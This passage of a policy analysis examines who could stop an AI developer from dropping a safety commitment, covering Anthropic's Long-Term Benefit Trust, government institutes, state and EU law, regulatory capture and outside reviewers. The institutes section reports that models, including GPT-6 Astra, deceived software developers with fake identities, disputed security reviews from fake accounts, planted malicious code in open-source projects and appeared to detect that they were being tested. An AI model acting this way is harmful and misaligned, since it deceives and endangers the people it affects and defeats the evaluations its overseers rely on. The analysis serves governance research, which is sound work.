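The trustees can elect directors, receive information and give advice, and approve certain safety decisions. The table shows how these powers apply to the decisions that matter most when a developer wants to abandon a commitment.

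| Decision | Who makes it | What the trustees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Electing or removing three of the directors | The trustees | Decide alone |
| Electing the designated director, or removing them without cause | The trustees, or employees if the nominating committee objects | Decide, unless employees overrule them |
| Going ahead when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trustees | Refuse to approve the Risk Report |
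| Going ahead for other reasons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Read the Risk Report after the executives approve it |
| Having outsiders review a Risk Report | The executives or the trustees | Require a review |
| Choosing the outside reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Reject its choice |
| Changing the safety policy | The board | Give advice |

The Trust's power over directors is in the company's charter, but its approval powers are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework. The board can change that policy by itself, so it can also take those approval powers away.

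Anthropic must regularly brief the trustees on model training, test results and safeguards, and send them each approved Risk Report along with staff criticisms of it. The trustees also get advance notice of some major events, such as, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or the sale of a majority of the shares. A trustee who reads all this should know about a dispute before it reaches the board.

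The trustees gained the rights to receive regular briefings, require a review and reject reviewers only in April 2026. They have used their power to elect directors, most recently when they appointed Narasimhan that month. It is less clear whether they have used their other powers. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy lists no review that they demanded and no approval that they withheld up to May 2026, but it wouldn't necessarily include such things.

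Anthropic has described the trust's role in different ways. When Bernanke joined, it wrote that the LTBT provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company, in its filing for the share offering, denied that the trustees had any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), found no explicit requirement in the filing that executives defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer and leaves that decision to the executives except in marginal-risk cases.

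### The gap between approving a report and approving a change

Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model mainly because a rival's model is already as dangerous, and the trustees refuse to approve the Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the two executives can propose deleting the requirement for the trustees' approval. The board votes after consulting the trustees who have just refused. The policy sets no minimum period for consultation, and Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the company could consult, vote and publish in one day. The executives could then approve the release themselves.

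The board could also delete the promise that stands in the way, much as it withdrew the pledge to pause in February 2026. The trustees could advise against that too, but couldn't stop it.

The timing of Risk Reports leaves another gap, so a company might not need to change anything. The reports don't accompany each release, and they cover models that are already public. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't explicitly require the trustees to approve it. The trustees might then vote on a report about a model that customers had been using for weeks. The policy ties their approval to "a decision to move forward", which suggests that approval should come first. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases, decides what the policy means.

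A bad excuse might get past the board more easily than past the trustees, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that each of five trustees and four trust-elected directors has a 25% chance of accepting the excuse, that they judge independently, and that the other three directors always accept it. A majority of the trustees would accept it about 10% of the time. A majority of the board would accept it about 68% of the time, because only one of the four trust-elected directors has to agree. The difference shrinks if people follow their colleagues. If the trustees always voted as a bloc, and so did the four directors, the trustees and the board would each accept the excuse 25% of the time.

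### How far the power to replace directors closes it

The trustees' best response to a board that ignores their advice is to replace the directors they elected. The threat of removal may be enough, because a director who knows that the trustees oppose a change and can remove her next week has a reason to listen to them.

But the trustees can't tell a director how to vote, and the law still requires directors to weigh stockholders' returns. Hastings or Narasimhan could sincerely conclude that the trustees were wrong, and might rather lose his seat than vote against his own judgement.

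If the threat failed, the trustees would need four votes to restore the old policy. They could get three by replacing directors on their own authority. If the designated director agreed with them, they would have the fourth. If not, the nominating committee could ask the employees to decide whether to remove that director, and the employees would in effect decide whether the safety commitment survived.

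It is hard to predict how Anthropic's employees would vote. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's employees may care more about their company's safety promises, and they would be voting on something less drastic than dismissing the chief executive. But they might also have just seen a rival launch a model and take their customers.

Replacing directors takes time, and Anthropic could release a model first. It could still withdraw the model, because customers use it on Anthropic's terms and don't receive the weights. Withdrawing it two weeks later would stop further misuse, but people would keep what they had already learned from it.

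The trustees' power over directors therefore closes part of the gap. It probably deters a board from repeatedly ignoring them, but it is a slow and uncertain way to stop one release. Anthropic could fix most of the problem by requiring the trustees' consent to any change that reduces their powers. The board could still amend the rest of the policy, so the company would be unlikely to get stuck with a rule that no longer made sense.

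### The founders' share

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November, selling shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before such a sale, had set out a new voting structure. The company amended the filing at least three times, the third on 17 November, but according to Zinner the final version kept the main features.

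The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Public investors share the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy, while Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock. The founders can therefore elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, but not the other four, because the trust elects those through a separate class of stock.

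If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their share of the vote follows the split among ordinary stockholders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling vote. The pledge weakens the financial reason to favour an early release, but not the attachment people have to a company they built or the belief that the world is safer if that company leads.

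The special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the jointly owned company for 90 days. The trust would still choose a majority of the board. According to the Reuters report, the board would then split into three similarly sized groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once used widely against hostile takeovers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Until then, on his reading of the filing, the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if the employees join them. They could do so, for example, in the vote on the designated director.

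### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree to most changes to the trust. But it also included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats.

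It is hard to establish how large a majority stockholders now need to override the trust. An automated fact-check on Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* found two routes in an older charter, one of which required 85% of the voting power. loops examined the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. It inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October.

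The 85% rule may no longer exist. If it still applies and counts the founders' special share, ordinary stockholders can't reach 85% alone because they have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the ordinary votes, some of which they own themselves. The trust would then be fairly well protected, because no one could end it against the trustees' wishes without the founders' agreement and broad support from investors.

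### The case for the trust

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts from the harm a company can do to outsiders. Customers and suppliers can negotiate price and terms, but the public can't charge the company for the danger its products create. Directors tend to put stockholders first because stockholders can elect, remove and sue them. A public benefit corporation lets its directors consider everyone else's interests, but nobody representing those interests can remove them. The trust is meant to be "a different kind of stockholder", with the power to elect and remove directors but no financial stake in the share price.

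The Trust addresses the main weakness of letting a developer judge itself. The trustees don't profit from a release, so they have less reason than the developer to underestimate the harm.

Anthropic expected the trust to deal with extreme events, not everyday business. In 2023 it gave the example that trustees could ensure leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by states, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. Less than three years later, Anthropic classed security of roughly that strength as something it could not promise on its own. The trustees may have agreed that this was sensible, but nobody outside has seen what they advised, so the episode isn't evidence for or against them.

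Some critics think that a body like this would have too much power. Fortune (2026) quotes the law professor Jesse Fried on the independent directors who guard the social mission of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. He complained that they could do whatever they liked, however much it damaged the parent company, Unilever, and that "they couldn't easily be removed". His objection applies equally to trustees. An arbiter that faces no consequences for a wrongful refusal might refuse too often.

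The stockholders' failsafe is Anthropic's answer to that worry, but it is also the main evidence in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Any power to remove bad trustees can also be used against good ones. Requiring a high supermajority is a reasonable compromise because stockholders can reach one only when dissatisfaction is widespread, but outsiders can't judge the compromise unless they know the required percentage.

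### Secrecy, self-selection and expertise

loops wants Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the charter mentions. The voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way, in which case the trust would be less independent than it looks. The share offering brought a lot of detail into the open, including the rule on the designated director. Still, an arbiter that asks the public to trust its verdicts should at least publish the terms on which others can overrule it. Those terms contain no secrets that would help anyone build a weapon.

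The trustees also choose new trustees. Frazier calls the selection of five people for the role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders' involvement in picking the first trustees might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic wrote that trustees chose new members "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has also had a say in later appointments.

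Every alternative to letting trustees choose their successors has its own problem. If investors chose the trustees, they would reintroduce the financial interest the trust is meant to exclude. A government might choose people who wanted its national champion to win. Self-selection avoids giving either group that power, and the departure of four of the original five trustees has reduced the influence of Anthropic's first choices. The remaining danger is that trustees, even acting in good faith, keep picking people the company finds agreeable.

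Mowshowitz raises the more practical objection that the LTBT still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. Their backgrounds are in global health, economics, national security and physics. The directors they have chosen don't make up for this. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, who made their careers in medicine and corporate finance.

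One reply is that choosing directors and questioning executives takes general judgement, and that people who have run a central bank or advised governments on weapons know how experts can mislead themselves. This is persuasive for electing directors but less so for approving a Risk Report, where the trustees have to decide whether a rival's model really is comparable and how much danger another model adds. They can ask for an outside review, which is probably why the April 2026 change matters more than it first appears. The simplest improvement would be to fill the vacant trustee seat with someone who has spent years testing AI models.

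### The ten-day case

Suppose the developer in the ten-day case has Anthropic's structure, and its promise to wait for the safeguard is part of its safety policy. Its executives ask the board to amend the promise, and they write a Risk Report explaining that a rival's release has already created the danger. The trustees can only comment on the amendment, but they can refuse to approve the report.

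Four or five people who already receive regular briefings could read it and meet within the ten days. If they doubted the comparison with the rival, they could demand an outside review. Reviewers receive a report up to a week after the trustees do and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict could arrive as late as day 37. If the trustees withheld approval until then, they would delay the release by 27 of the 50 days that the promise required. The policy doesn't provide for conditional approval, but the executives might offer to limit the release to vetted customers in return for quick approval.

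The executives could also play down the rival and argue that the interim safeguard makes the risk acceptable by itself. A marginal-risk argument would then no longer play a major role, and the trustees would only receive the report. The trustees could object to the board and threaten to remove its members, but the model might already be public by the time they had replaced anyone.

The trustees are more independent than any arbiter inside OpenAI, because they own no part of Anthropic and don't help run it. But Anthropic's leaders chose the first trustees and hear about every candidate, which makes the trustees less independent of them.

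The trustees know less about AI itself than the developer's staff, and less than Kolter and Christiano on OpenAI's committee. They can draw on outside reviewers' expertise, but a ruling would then take about a month instead of days.

The trustees' resistance to capture depends on who is trying to influence them. Investors would struggle, since buying more stock doesn't give them a vote on who becomes a trustee. A government might find it easier, because Fontaine and Stubbs both have long ties to American national security, and people with that background may be more receptive than others to the argument that a careful American company has to stay ahead. The company's leaders have the simplest method, because they don't need to persuade the trustees. With four votes on the board, they can remove the trustees' power to approve a Risk Report, and the founders choose who fills three of the board's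 seats.

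## Government safety institutes and regulators

A company can't vote to remove a government body's powers, as Anthropic's board could with its trustees' veto. Public officials also don't lose sales when a release is delayed by fifty days. The law determines what they can do when a developer gives a bad excuse for abandoning a commitment. An institute that only tests and advises can do nothing more once a developer ignores its warning, whereas a regulator may be able to forbid a release, take a model off the market or fine the developer. In Britain and the United States, the public bodies that know most about AI models can only test and advise.

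### The British and American institutes

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from AI companies. The institute evaluated over 30 advanced models in its first two years and shared the results mainly with the government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

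No statute entitles the institute to see a model. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before release, and they could stop, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them. This matters little while both sides are looking for flaws together, but it would be a serious problem if the institute had to refuse a developer permission to abandon a safety commitment.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. Under an earlier name, CAISI signed agreements in August 2024 to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. Its staff has numbered in the dozens, far fewer than the British institute's. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to guard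 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An agency would find it hard to judge American developers impartially while acting as their advocate abroad.

Both institutes have tested models from competing companies, which a developer's board cannot easily do. In September 2025, for example, CAISI reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. An arbiter needs that kind of comparison when a developer says a rival has released a model without safeguards.

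### What the British institute found in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, which the company had classed as Critical for hacking. On 28 September, the UK institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. According to the details Jackson quotes, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

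The model often appeared to detect it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently in the real world. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for this kind of testing, said the behaviour was still concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real. Few people outside a developer could have run those tests or assessed that objection.

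But the findings came 25 days after the release, and the institute had no power to make OpenAI withdraw the model or add a safeguard. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but there is no public evidence that the institute had any part in that decision.

The institute has had trouble with its own tests too. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that during routine testing in the summer, agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute disclosed this within about a week, and in October it described changes to its evaluation security and the work that remained.

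### Changing a safety framework in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this duty applies to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification".

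No one has to find the developer's justification convincing. If a developer wrote that it changed its framework because a rival had released a similar model, the state could not reject the change on the grounds that the reason was poor. The developer also doesn't have to justify the change before acting on it. It could amend its framework on day 1, release the model on day 10 and give its justification on day 31.

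The state has stronger grounds to act if the developer misleads people. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or whether it complies with its framework. A developer would take a legal risk if it left an old promise on its website while following a new one, or if it invented facts about a rival. The law excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This test is stricter than the good-faith test for self-judging clauses, which a sincere but unreasonable belief would pass. But the prohibition applies to what the developer tells the public, not to its decision to abandon a commitment.

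Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $68 million in fifty days. If a new model accounted for a tenth of that, releasing it fifty days early would bring in nearly seven times the maximum penalty for a single violation.

A developer can also choose which of its promises the law covers. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document California requires, and uses the older *Preparedness Framework* to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If a court accepted that division, breaking a promise in the *Preparedness Framework* would not by itself violate the duty to comply, although lying about it still might. The state could then be least able to enforce the company's most demanding promises.

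New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have judged a developer's excuse for abandoning a commitment against that standard. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The final version, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but a developer won't need that office's permission to release a model or change its safety framework.

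### Changing a safety framework in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. When they change their safety frameworks, they must record how and why, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated version within five business days of confirming the change, but they don't have to wait for an answer.

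The code lets a developer do lighter testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model, which can be another company's. This wouldn't help a developer that wanted to copy a careless rival. The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, and the developer must know enough about that model's design and safeguards to make the comparison. A rival's unprotected model would fail the first condition and probably the second. But signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer could try to include a marginal-risk argument in them, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether to challenge it.

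| | California | New York (from January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must do after a change | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Much the same | Send it to the AI Office within five business days, with reasons |
| Can officials reject the reason? | No | No | Indirectly, if they find the remaining risk unacceptable |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | No | They can restrict or recall a model |
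| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists information requests, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so it reviews a developer's decision after it is made, but it can reverse that decision.

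If a developer offers to take measures against a systemic risk while the Commission is already investigating it or negotiating with it, the Act lets the Commission make that offer legally binding. The Commission would then decide whether the developer could abandon the commitment. The developer could no longer drop it by amending its own policy, and would have to persuade the Commission that circumstances had changed.

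The first formal cases will probably open soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps in December 2026 or January 2027. The investigations would cover OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three organisations during tests. The Commission requested information in October and says it is still assessing the replies.

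Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and the Commission may not open a case until five or six months later, which gives some idea of the Commission's pace, although neither incident concerns an excuse for dropping a promise.

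### Capture theory

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the best-known account of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and that it generally operates mainly for their benefit, because a few companies share the gains from a favourable rule while the whole public shares the cost. Suppose a lenient rule is worth $20 million to each of five developers and costs each of 300 million people one dollar. The public loses three times what the developers gain, but the developers will hire lobbyists to secure the rule, and few people will spend time opposing it to save a dollar.

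Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farms had more trucks, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they carried goods over long distances.

Other economists refined the theory of regulatory capture. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that officials also need votes, so they rarely give an industry everything it wants. In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole focused on information, since a regulator can help a company by keeping quiet about what it knows. Later writers noticed a milder form of capture, in which officials come to share the outlook of the people they work with and might one day work for. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), warned that critics allege capture too easily. They wanted evidence that an industry had pushed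 policy away from the public interest, because an industry may like a rule that also benefits the public.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Airlines can't fly an aircraft design in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, which gives the FAA a veto that the AI institutes lack. But the FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking for it. By late 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a fuel-efficient new model from Airbus, and wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training.

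The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing made the software more powerful during development. The company later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this, although a jury acquitted one of them of fraud. Pilots' manuals didn't describe the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

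The months between the two 737 MAX crashes are the closest parallel to an AI developer's request for an exception. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and many others had already done so.

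There is a good case that this was capture. A House committee found in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request on other safety questions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress had also expanded delegation in a law passed weeks before the first crash, which fits Stigler's theory well.

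Deception also explains part of the failure. Even a wholly independent official can approve a dangerous design if the manufacturer conceals what the design does. US passenger airlines also had an excellent safety record under delegation, losing only one passenger in an accident in the nine years before the Lion Air crash. The FAA was probably both captured and deceived, and each made the other worse, because managers inclined to trust Boeing had less reason to look for what it was hiding.

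An AI regulator would be even more tempted to delegate, because developers release models every few months and their staff know the models best. If it let those staff assess the safeguards and the rival's model, the regulator would still hold the veto, but its decisions would reflect much of the developer's bias.

### When the government wants the commitment dropped

A government may have its own reasons for wanting a developer to abandon a safety commitment. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while similar restrictions were in force. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked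 the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such work.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic's new policy, which had taken a year to prepare, also took effect on 24 February, probably by coincidence.

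Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before declaring it a threat. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

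A federal appeals court in Washington took a different view on 25 September, upholding by two votes to one the Pentagon's separate decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The same court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion, and expressed reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

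Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban remains in force.

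The government has a serious argument. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that armed forces face operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Unlike a company, an elected government also answers to voters for how it fights. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

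An arbiter that could only hold a developer to a promise or release it from one could not have ordered Anthropic to drop its limits. But another part of the same government could still make the promise ruinously expensive to keep. In September 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said he trusted Anthropic because it had done what the administration asked. If CAISI ruled on safety commitments, a developer might reasonably wonder whether its standing with the administration would affect the verdict.

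### Proposals for a licensing body

Still, others besides Jackson have proposed that developers should need a government's permission to release their most capable models. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

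Developers can easily ignore the British institute's advice, but they would be legally bound by a licensing body's decisions. A licensing body could also demand a rival developer's test results and apply one rule to every developer in the country, so that no company had to wait while its domestic competitors went ahead. It would have neither power over developers in other countries.

Critics doubt that a licensing body could decide quickly enough. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a new drug in about ten months, or six for a priority case. It can move faster when it has prepared. It had followed the trials of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for months, and it authorised the vaccine 21 days after the company applied. A licensing body could similarly test models during training, but 21 days is still about twice as long as the developer in the ten-day case wants to wait.

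The British institute has recruited capable people on public salaries, so finding experts is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. A licensing body would need many more of them, and enough computing power to repeat a developer's tests.

Political influence is harder to deal with. Stigler would expect established developers to favour a licence that newcomers couldn't afford, and Altman's early support for licensing is consistent with that. Officials might also refuse too many requests for fear of blame. After the Pentagon dispute, a developer has reason to fear that an administration would grant licences to its friends. Fixed terms, published reasons and a right of appeal would help, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended.

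### The ten-day case

Under current California law, the developer in the ten-day case can amend its framework, release the model and publish its reasons afterwards. If it releases the model without amending the framework, the Attorney General can sue, but the fifty days will end long before a court imposes a penalty.

In the EU, the AI Office would receive the amended framework by about the seventh day. Its staff could immediately ask why a rival's release made the risk acceptable, and a possible fine of 3% of turnover might persuade the developer to limit the release to vetted customers. If the developer didn't, a formal order would probably come too late. In the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, two months have passed since the Commission sent its questions.

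The British institute could help within the ten days if both companies had already given it access. It may have tested the rival's model before release, in which case it could say whether the two models were comparable and try to break the interim safeguard. The developer could then publish the institute's opinion, or go ahead whatever it said.

A licensing body with the same access could refuse permission. Its effect would depend largely on what happened if it hadn't finished its review by the tenth day. If the developer needed explicit approval, it would have to wait for a slow regulator to finish, even when it had a good reason to abandon the commitment. A slow regulator would leave the decision to the developer if silence counted as consent.

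Public bodies depend less on a developer's profits than any board or trust does, but they are more exposed to politics. A government that buys a developer's models, or wants its own companies to beat China's, has a stake in the decision. Expertise also varies. The British institute could probably judge the technical questions now, while a state attorney general would have to hire people who could. Public bodies are also the slowest arbiters considered so far, unless they already have access to the models when the request arrives.

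A developer can't appoint or dismiss government officials or rewrite their powers, so it can't capture them in the ways that work most easily on a board or a trust. But it can still refuse the British institute access, supply most of a regulator's evidence, or lobby legislators before they grant any powers, as companies did in New York.

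## Independent auditors and outside reviewers

A private auditor can test a developer's models and read its confidential file without owning part of the company or working for a government. Several AI developers already let outside organisations do some of this. They have asked these organisations for facts and opinions, but no developer is known to have let one decide whether the developer may abandon a safety commitment.

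### Checking, reviewing and ruling

A compliance check establishes whether a developer followed its own procedures, such as running the tests it promised and keeping safeguards switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had failed to notice the gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. A checker with access to the right logs might have found the gap sooner, without judging how dangerous the models were.

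In a risk review, reviewers assess whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion about the danger. This takes more judgement than checking whether the developer ran the tests it promised, because it can run them all and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results.

An arbiter deciding whether a developer may break its promise needs to know whether the risk argument is sound. It also has to interpret the promise, weigh the harm delay would cause and consider how other developers would react. People who are excellent at testing models may have no special skill at those other tasks. The arbiter's ruling also has to bind the developer, unlike a review, which anyone can offer.

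### When Anthropic asks for outside review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Redactions are significant if they prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with the company. Tying review to redactions is sensible, since outside review matters most when the public can't see the evidence. But a heavily redacted report on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't need outside review unless Anthropic judged that the model had also crossed the research threshold, or the trustees of the LTBT asked for a review.

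Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the trustees' approval. Its ban on financial interests and close personal relationships applies to the reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation. The ban covers relatives, romantic partners and housemates of Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't mention friends or former employees. The rule against depending "entirely" on AI companies wouldn't necessarily exclude a reviewer that got 80% of its income from them.

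Reviewers see almost everything in the report, because Anthropic may withhold material from them only for legal reasons. Anthropic doesn't promise them access to the models or the raw data behind the report, though it expects to spend some time answering their questions. It may also give different sections to different reviewers, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read the whole argument.

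Anthropic only requests comments within 30 days and sets no consequence for missing the deadline. The decision may also come before the review, though Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish first and may require this later.

The reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning and any claims they dispute, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions were reasonable and whether the redacted material matters to their disagreements. They can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

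Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the reviewers' advice or respond to it, but hopes their judgements will "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees. It calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations do this work.

Anthropic's separate yearly third-party review covers procedure and expressly excludes "substantive outcomes." The company would pass even if its board withdrew a promise for a bad reason, provided the board followed the amendment procedure.

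### What reviewers have disputed

METR, the nonprofit that suggested safety frameworks in 2023, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The earliest review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's case that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The review came out 29 days after the date of the version METR had received, and Anthropic revised the report in the meantime. METR found the evidence in the revised version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

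METR (2026) made the sharpest criticism in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before being able to automate it completely.

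METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations had since suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

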